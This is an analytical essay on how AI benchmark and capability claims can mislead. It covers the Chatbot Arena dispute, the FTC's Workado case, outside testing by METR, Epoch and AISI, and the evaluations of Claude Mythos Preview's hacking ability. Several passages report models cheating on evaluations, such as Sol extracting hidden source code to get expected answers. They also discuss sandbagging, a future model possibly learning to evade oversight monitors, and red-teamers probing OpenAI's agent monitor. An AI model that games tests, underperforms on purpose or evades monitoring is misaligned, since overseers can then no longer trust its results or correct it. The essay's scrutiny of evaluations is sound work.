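### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known accusation of hidden selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of their contests.

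*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many variants on the site under false names and published the score of only one. It counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, ten from Google in the first three months of 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. As an experiment, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the organizers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A developer who published only the better score would have gained several places each time.

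The leaderboard's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They also said that the two identical copies' scores did not really disagree, because their margins of error overlapped. They estimated that a developer who tested 50 variants would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. They promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 fresh votes.

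Singh and colleagues argued that chance can give two equally good models different scores, and that a company with many entries can take advantage of this. Their criticism still applies even though the margins overlap.

LMArena has the better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread between variants arbitrarily. The real experiment suggests a smaller effect. Its margins of error were about 20 points either way, which normally corresponds to a standard error of about 10. With that standard error, the best-scoring of ten equally good variants would gain about 15 points by chance, and the best of 27 about 20. That is enough to climb several places, but new votes would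 gradually correct it. A score on a fixed set of questions stays too high until someone tests the model on other questions.

Companies can also gain from real differences between variants. LMArena thinks it is good for its site to help developers find the model people like best. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the other variants' scores remain secret, although they would show how reliably a company builds good models. A model can also get better at pleasing the site's voters without improving much at anything else. When Singh and colleagues trained models on Arena data, the models' win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. But past results on ArenaHard and the Arena leaderboard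 have agreed closely, so a similar but smaller effect there seems likely.

### Unusual conditions

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o reported that it scored 88.7% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering, but the other models in the comparison had answered without that prompt. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The best of them, Claude 3 Opus, scored 86.8%, so most of GPT-4o's 1.9-point lead came from the prompt. Chan notes that OpenAI's caption mentioned the prompting for GPT-4o but didn't make clear that the other models were tested without it. OpenAI's o3 score on FrontierMath, which the next section discusses, also depended heavily on the test conditions.

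A comparison may also be unfair because it uses a rival's old score. In 2024 Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4 using scores OpenAI had published a year earlier. OpenAI had since released better versions called GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with results for both. Anthropic had a reasonable excuse, since it used OpenAI's official numbers and mentioned higher ones in a footnote. But many readers concluded that Claude was clearly ahead of the GPT-4 they could use at the time.

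AI developers commonly copy rival models' scores from other documents. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined technical reports on 40 language models that anyone can download. Only eight reports used scores from rerunning the rival models under a single setup, while 22 took at least some scores from other reports. Copying scores saves money, and it is sometimes necessary because a rival's model is no longer available. But readers can't tell whether a gap between a copied score and a new one comes from the models or from how different teams tested them.

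### Descriptions that are too broad

LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and its creators describe it as one. Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under "reasoning". xAI first called it "coding" and later "cost-efficient intelligence", and Alibaba once listed it under "text". Some of these labels are defensible because programming requires reasoning, but a score of 80% on LiveCodeBench is much stronger evidence about programming than about reasoning in general. This is again a problem of construct validity. A reader who sees a higher "reasoning" score in a new release may also not notice that it comes from a different test.

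Developers can also give a false impression of what caused a result. When a technical report presents a new component alongside a high score, readers may assume that the component produced the score. Developers can check this by training the model with and without the component while keeping the model's size and training data the same. Türkoğlu counted 73 claims in the 40 reports that some part of a model's design or training was new. The developers had tested the part separately for 19 of these claims, reported a comparison in which other things also changed for 20, and reported no comparison for 34.

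An untested component may still help. Training a large model twice is expensive, and a company may prefer to spend the money on improving the model. But Türkoğlu cites earlier research in which most proposed changes to the standard design brought no improvement when other researchers tested them under common conditions. The success of a whole model is therefore weak evidence that any one part helps. The counts are also somewhat uncertain, because AI models coded the claims, a third model settled 33 of the 73, and no person has checked the results. The audit excludes the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

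### Claims too vague to test

Anthropic said that Claude 3 Opus showed "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks". The sentence doesn't specify which people, which tasks or how near. If Opus failed at a task that most adults find easy, Anthropic could reply that the task wasn't complex, or that "near-human" allows for some failures. Because no result would clearly refute the claim, test results can't do much to confirm it.

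Such a claim becomes testable when someone adds the missing details. For example, the claim "Claude 3 Opus answers questions about long contracts as accurately as newly qualified lawyers" could be shown to be false. Companies have little reason to add these details, because a vague sentence can make just as strong an impression. Chan quotes a headline from the news site Ars Technica that repeated Anthropic's phrase "near-human" in connection with an "AI war" but included none of the benchmark scores.

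### How far to trust an announcement

Readers have the most reason to distrust a company's comparison when the models are close. The company picks the tests, the variant, the number of attempts, the prompts, the rivals and the labels, and readers rarely see the alternatives. Each choice may be reasonable, but a company that wants to sell its model will tend to make them all in its own favor. Together, these choices can easily change the result by more than the gap between two leading models. On MMLU, the step-by-step prompt alone added 1.5 points to GPT-4o's score, almost four times its lead over Opus under equal conditions. Epoch found that published scores are accurate, but a company can use all of these methods without publishing a wrong score.

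Announcements are most credible when they report large gaps in scores. If the standard error is 2.5 points, a company would have to test hundreds of millions of equally good variants to gain 15 points just by picking the one that scored highest. Better prompts or software can produce a gap that large, as OpenAI's tripled score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games showed, but in those cases the system really did solve the problems. The main exception is contamination, which can also produce a large gap. Inventing a score is risky because rivals and independent testers can rerun most tests once a model is on sale. Chan tells readers not to trust AI press releases but writes that specific claims about benchmark performance are "almost always correct".

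Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3 with an old version of GPT-4 exaggerated Claude 3's lead, but Chan, who used both models, still found Claude 3 slightly better. A reader who ignored small leads and vague praise but believed the large differences on named tests would have been right more often than one who dismissed the whole announcement.

### What happens when an accuracy claim lacks support

US law requires companies to have evidence for what they advertise. The FTC applied this rule to an AI product in its 2025 case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised that the tool could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written something, and its advertisements named ChatGPT, Claude and other sources of AI text.

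The number was real, but it applied only to academic writing. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying AI model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it reached 98.3% accuracy on academic text. Workado promoted it mainly for marketing copy and other everyday text, without testing it on either. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

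The FTC then described its own numbers too broadly. Its April 2025 announcement of the proposed settlement gave 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general text, and an official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written passages the model caught, and a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the human-written passages. If half of the test passages were human-written and both figures come from the same test, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human-written ones. The tool was therefore better than a coin toss, though Workado's claim was still far from the truth.

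The complaint charged that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked support for it when it made the claim. The FTC therefore did not have to prove how accurate the tool was, only that Workado had no good evidence for the figure it advertised. The same advertisements made the vaguer claim that the tool was "one of the most trusted", but the FTC did not include that phrase in the charge.

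Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC reported that the commissioners voted 3–0 to make the order final after a public comment period. Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC after one year and then annually for three more years. As published in April, the order required no payment. But each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088, and the agency's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) says the Workado order generally lasts for 20 years.

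The April text of the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) also requires evidence from tests that qualified people have conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. Workado has to keep records of how it prevented overlap between training and test data, and of why the test data suit how customers will use the product. It also has to keep any results that contradict its claims, so a company under such an order could still advertise its best result but couldn't discard the others.

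The FTC has since become more lenient toward AI companies in some respects. In December 2025 it canceled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, because the possibility of misuse did not make the tool illegal. DiResta reports that the agency still pursues false claims about what AI products can do. In a draft policy from July 2026, the agency says that an AI system's mistakes are not necessarily a legal problem, but that a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely those mistakes are. None of the cases DiResta describes involves a leading developer's benchmark scores. Such scores would probably be harder to challenge than Workado's 98.3%, since a developer that names the test and reports the score correctly has evidence for exactly what it said, even if it left out less flattering results.

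## What makes a test independent

A company that tests its own model chooses the questions, the settings and which results to publish. An outside tester can make some of these choices, but rarely all of them. In the strict sense, a test is independent only if the developer does not control the tester and cannot veto the results. Few tests of unreleased models meet that standard. For example, METR (2026) called its test of GPT-5.6 Sol independent, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. METR took no payment, used its own tasks, and says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

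A tester can be independent of the model's developer in some respects but not in others, so it helps to ask who pays for the test, who owns the questions, who chooses the model version, who sets the computing budget, who can see the model's reasoning, and who can block publication.

### Where developers have influence

Donations provide most of METR's funding. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But developers give it many free tokens (the units of text in which they bill for model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as tests. A tester that needs free access has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test but never accepts money that depends on the result. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for developers to pay into a common fund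 for assessments. A developer could then no longer punish a critical tester by withdrawing funding, although the industry would still be paying for the tests.

Who owns the questions matters because a developer that has them can train on them, deliberately or by accident. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the rest. It also reports only overall statistics, so a developer can't find out which tasks its model failed and train for those.

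Testers of an unreleased model have to test whichever checkpoint the developer sends. In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, receiving an early checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11 it learned that the second was the final version, and a day later that a bug might have affected this version and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. METR did set the token limit itself, allowing 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its earlier tests. It found that the model gained little beyond 5 million.

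A model's written reasoning can reveal that it is cheating or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). OpenAI let METR read Codex-Max's reasoning, but without a guarantee that OpenAI would keep no copy of the data, so any secret task METR ran this way might have stayed on OpenAI's computers. METR examined the reasoning from 81 runs and hopes to cover all its main runs in future tests.

METR signed a nondisclosure agreement for both OpenAI models. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information, although METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for secrets. Sato, a METR employee, said that OpenAI's review of one report removed details of METR's questions to OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, but that none of these cuts affected the conclusions. Under SecureBio's stricter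 rules, developers may point out confidential business information but can't remove a result because it is unflattering.

METR warns readers not to treat its Sol test as formal oversight that the public can rely on. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* makes the same point about METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, describing them as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR was not entitled to share its findings from those tests with outsiders.

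Financial independence and freedom to publish don't always go together. METR took no money from OpenAI but needed its approval to publish. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build a mathematics benchmark, and Epoch AI later published a result on it that embarrassed OpenAI.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. On December 20, OpenAI announced a new reasoning model, o3, with a score of 25.2%. No earlier model had solved more than 2% of the problems.

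The same day, Epoch publicly disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark in a footnote to an updated version of its research paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. According to a forum post cited in the article, the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role, and most had believed that only Epoch would use their work.

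Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch planned to hold back. Epoch could test any model on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

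OpenAI got the 25.2% by testing its own model on problems it owned, and it had the answers to many of them. It had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on the held-back problems, which were not ready yet.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on April 18 Epoch published its own result of about 10% for the model. Another new OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored between 15% and 19%. Chance is unlikely to explain o3's drop, because a gap of 15 points would be about 3.5 times its standard error even if each test had used only 150 problems.

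Two other explanations for the gap have direct support. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that OpenAI's December score came from a prerelease version of the model, and that FrontierMath contained a different number of problems by April. If the April set was harder on average, the same model would have scored lower on it. It isn't clear how much of the gap each change explains.

OpenAI may also have given o3 more test-time compute in December, or used a better harness. The evidence for these explanations is only indirect. Changing such settings has shifted other scores by more than 15 points, including Astra's on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, so it is plausible that the same thing happened with o3.

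A more damaging suspicion is that OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions. The April result is some evidence against this, because a model that had memorized most of the answers would probably have scored far above 10%. It is not conclusive, because the December version of o3 was different. The 50 held-back problems allow a more direct but rough check. For a model that scores about 25%, the standard error on 50 problems is about 6 points, so chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 13 points between its scores on those problems and on the other 250.

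Both scores were probably accurate, and the o3 released in April was probably either weaker than the system OpenAI had advertised in December or run with less computing power. Independent testing still mattered, because customers could learn of the difference only from a test of the released model.

Afterwards, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose sponsors publicly. It also contacted the mathematicians individually. These changes dealt with secrecy more than with Epoch's dependence on OpenAI. OpenAI still owned the problems, including the 50 whose solutions it could not see, and it commissioned harder ones.

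### What outside testers can miss

An independent tester has less reason to want a high score, but may also have less time and know less about the model. A tester who fails to get a model's best performance will underestimate what the model can do.

METR's main measure is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has the model attempt tasks of many lengths, and fits a curve to the success rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. For Codex-Max, METR used 170 software tasks and estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours.

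METR then looked for reasons this estimate might be too low. It tried OpenAI's harness, which seemed to do worse than METR's. Leaving out seven tasks that looked broken raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had also marked 14 runs as failures because the model had cheated, and counting them as successes gave about 3 hours 50 minutes. Both changes together gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

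However, METR could not check everything. OpenAI told METR that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities, and that the company had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. METR wrote that it had assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

By the time METR tested Sol, in June 2026, the treatment of cheating mattered far more. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate now depended almost entirely on how it counted such runs:

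| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR ran its own test but did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. To reach that conclusion, it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which came from Sol's developer, OpenAI.

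METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR relied primarily on background information about trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It had 10 business days of access to the model and ran only a few tests of its own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An outsider who works from the developer's figures will have trouble noticing if one is wrong, though they can still find weaknesses in the developer's argument.

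Deeper access can compensate for some of this. METR (2026) published observations on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2, but referred readers to a later assessment based on much more of Anthropic's internal information. Outsiders can also test a company's safeguards directly. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR argues that such access will become necessary. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which reassured METR because it suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. But a future model that seems better behaved may have learned to avoid detection, and tests of the model alone can't rule that out.

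### Governments as testers

Government institutes have the same problem with access. In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release generally. But R&D World, citing the New York Times, reported that the European Commission had met with Anthropic at least three times without getting access.

A publicly funded institute may also not check the claims customers care about. The UK's AISI gives priority to misuse, effects on society, and systems that act autonomously, so a buyer who wants to know whether a model writes good financial reports will have to look elsewhere. Governments are trying to make their evaluation methods more alike. A network of ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, published best practices for evaluation in July 2026 (NAAIMES (2026)).

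Testers don't need the developer's help if anyone can download the model, which is how CAISI, the US government's testing center, could examine DeepSeek V4 Pro. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluation reports, 12 of them on partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen).

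With a downloaded model, the tester chooses the version and the computing budget, can read all the written reasoning, and needs nobody's permission to publish. But the developer won't warn the tester about a bad setting or explain what was in the training data, so the result may be too low because of poor elicitation or too high because of contamination. A tester may also have its own interests. CAISI found that a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trails American ones. CAISI is independent of DeepSeek, but it may have an interest in that finding because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. Anyone who doubts the result can download the same model and repeat the tests.

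### When a low score suits the developer

Developers want high scores on coding tests, but they may prefer low scores on tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Under their own safety policies, OpenAI and Anthropic add safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. Safeguards cost money and can drive away customers by blocking harmless requests. Anthropic, for example, is still trying to reduce false alarms from Claude Opus 5.5's cybersecurity filters.

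A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything, by not trying very hard. In 2025, a critic of the companies' safety reports collected several apparent examples. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for its model Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. When other researchers repeated one set of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on an AI research test with a single attempt allowed, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score for several attempts.

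The critic admitted to cherry-picking these cases, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The cases are good evidence that developers sometimes badly underestimate their models, but not that they do so on purpose. Haste would lead to the same underestimates, and Google DeepMind corrected its own number.

The critic's main objection was that the companies didn't explain why their results meant that a model was safe. OpenAI ran four biology tests on o3. The model did well on the first, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain why they couldn't already do so. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet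 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but Opus 4 might itself be dangerous, and a weaker model could be dangerous too.

These are strong objections to the reports, but they don't show that the models were dangerous. The critic accepted, for example, that Google DeepMind's results on hacking were low enough to suggest safety.

### Whether the 2026 reports are better

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends outside assessments that can confirm a company's claims and add expertise the company lacks. This partly answers the criticism, but the Forum recommends these assessments only "where appropriate", which leaves developers a lot of discretion.

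A developer can also assume that its model is dangerous and add the safeguards regardless of how it scores. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the family, even the cheapest, as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so it can no longer avoid those safeguards by getting a low score. But the incentive to get a low score remains wherever a developer says that a model falls short of a threshold, as OpenAI does for AI self-improvement.

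Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives more explicit reasons than the 2025 reports the critic examined. Anthropic assumes that the model can help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, because it differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still has several of the weaknesses that ruled out the higher rating for that model. This is still an argument by comparison, but it is better than the one for Sonnet 4 because it cites specific failures, so readers can tell what kind of improvement would change Anthropic's mind.

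Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its scientists and engineers in AI research, and says external testing was consistent with this. METR, one of the outside testers, is more cautious and calls its evaluation preliminary (METR, 2026). It tested the model on five tasks, with 10 business days of access, and says the work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

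Outsiders now sometimes review a company's argument about a model's risks as well as the model. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

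Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating it completely. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and published reviews of both the original and the planned changes, so readers can see what the outside review corrected.

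## A claim examined in parts: Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap" in cyber skills, and that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Almost nobody outside the company could test the model. It had reportedly found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

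Anthropic did not put the model on sale. It gave access to 11 partners, including Microsoft and Apple, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million in free use.

Nobody can test "a leap" as it stands, but the announcement contains narrower claims that evidence could support or undermine:

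| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model is much better than earlier ones at exploiting known flaws | Scores close to what the trend in earlier models predicts |
| It is much better at finding unknown flaws | Earlier models finding as many for the same money |
| It has found thousands of serious flaws | Reviewers rejecting most of them or rating them as minor |
| Releasing it to everyone would be dangerous | Similar models going on sale without safeguards and without more successful attacks |

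A model can be dangerous without being much better than its predecessors. Much of the dispute arose because some people were arguing about the danger and others about the improvement.

### Sceptics and defenders

Some critics suspected a publicity stunt. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus quoted a friend in cybersecurity who didn't doubt some of the results but couldn't tell under what conditions the model had found the flaws or how much people had helped. Marcus praised Anthropic's restraint, but passed on another friend's point that outsiders can't tell a sincere warning from advertising. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and wrote that Mythos is not better than other models at finding flaws.

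The most widely cited evidence for this view came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI tool for finding flaws. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, AISLE showed eight other models code from Anthropic's published examples, and all eight recognized a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, points out that AISLE had told the models where to look and what to look for, and that only one of the eight fully recognized the old OpenBSD flaw. It adds that Schneier apparently advises AISLE.

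Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder test. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, asked five other models to search the whole file that contained each flaw. None found either flaw without very revealing hints.

Neither experiment shows which model finds more flaws overall. Both used flaws that Anthropic chose from Mythos Preview's successes, so a rival model that could find ten other flaws might still have failed Semgrep's test.

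In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, one of the defenders, put the chance that people had overstated the model at 50%. He argued that the benchmarks sceptics cited don't measure the ability to find serious unknown flaws. Anthropic had also published digital fingerprints of its undisclosed findings, so anyone could check later that it had them. Wiblin thought people should worry more if OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, was just as good. But he withdrew his own description of Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". A model may find flaws in an operating system without being able to combine them into a successful attack.

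In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the suspicion that the warnings were marketing. He argued that AI companies are more likely to play dangers down, and that a false warning would be a poor advertisement because others could eventually check it.

### Exploiting known flaws

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separates finding software flaws from exploiting them, two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. Finding a flaw means noticing a weakness in a program, and exploiting it means using that weakness to make the program do something its owner does not allow. An attacker needs both skills, but a new model may be much better at only one.

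For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and fitted a straight line to the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), so the trend would have reached its April score around November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

These intervals overlap, so they don't rule out a small difference between the two models. But some individual tests show a large difference. ExploitBench is a set of 41 browser flaws that OpenAI later used for Astra. Mythos Preview took full control of the program for 16 to 18 of these flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so for one or two.

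Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index comes from four sources. Anthropic designed one of them, a benchmark, and supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. That support doesn't make the two tests unfair. A Carnegie Mellon researcher and a professor created ExploitBench, according to Anthropic, and other companies' models can be tested on it too. Still, the fourth source, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is the most useful check because it is a government body with no product to sell.

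### Attacks on simulated networks

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

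A model can become the first to finish a long task through steady progress rather than a leap in ability, because modest improvements on each step compound. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps in a row, with the same chance of success at each. If that chance is 90%, it finishes about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.034). If it is 96%, it finishes about 27% of the time. In AISI's results, the average number of steps completed rose less sharply than the number of full completions. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

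Yet the completions may matter more for security, because an attacker who takes over the whole network can do much more damage than one who gets halfway. They are also better for judging what models can do now, although the steps are better for judging how fast models are improving.

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

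The test may also have understated the model's ability, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and the model was still making progress at that limit. Mythos Preview would probably do better than this result on the same network with more computing, but worse against a company with a good security team.

### Why early comparisons with GPT-5.5 misled

At the end of April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared this with Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 and concluded that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners.

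AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for a newer checkpoint, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5's figure was now 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither the early checkpoint nor any other model had ever finished "Cooling Tower".

Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" are too few to establish the gap between the two models by themselves. If the models were equally good, luck alone would give Mythos Preview a lead of at least 6 to 3 about 18% of the time. The results from "Cooling Tower" and the newer benchmarks make luck a less likely explanation.

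The other problem was saturation. AISI had six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed a limit on tokens.

Anthropic's launch figures had a similar weakness. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI suspects that unclear instructions keep even excellent models well below 100% on CyberGym. The benchmark could separate Mythos Preview from the weaker Opus 4.6, but it was of little use for comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out later, left more room for higher scores.

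### Finding unknown flaws

Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it used a public register where software companies and researchers publish the flaws they find, usually with a severity rating. It counted the flaws rated high or critical from 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

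The timing fits Anthropic's claim, but the organizations also began searching much harder. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing for this purpose, and OpenAI started a similar program in May. Two possible causes changed together, which researchers call confounding, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on an older model and finds ten flaws, then spends $36,000 a month on a new model and finds 36. Its count has risen by 260%, almost exactly the rise in May, although the new model finds no more flaws per dollar than the old one. In practice the easy flaws run out, so finding 36 in a month with the old model would probably cost more than $36,000. But nobody outside these organizations knows how much their spending rose.

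A fixed-budget comparison would remove this problem. Testers would give both models the same budget and the same code, which neither had searched before. Reviewers would then check every reported flaw without knowing which model had reported it. If the new model found more real flaws, extra spending could not explain the difference. If both found about the same number, extra spending would probably explain most of the rise in the public records.

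The testers would still have to decide whether to give the models equal budgets in tokens or in dollars. Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much as those of Opus 4.6, so with equal dollar budgets Opus could use five times as many tokens. Mythos Preview could therefore find more flaws than Opus when their token budgets are equal but fewer when their dollar budgets are. A company with a limited budget should care more about the dollar comparison. Someone worried about rare flaws would want a list of those that only one model found, however much the search cost.

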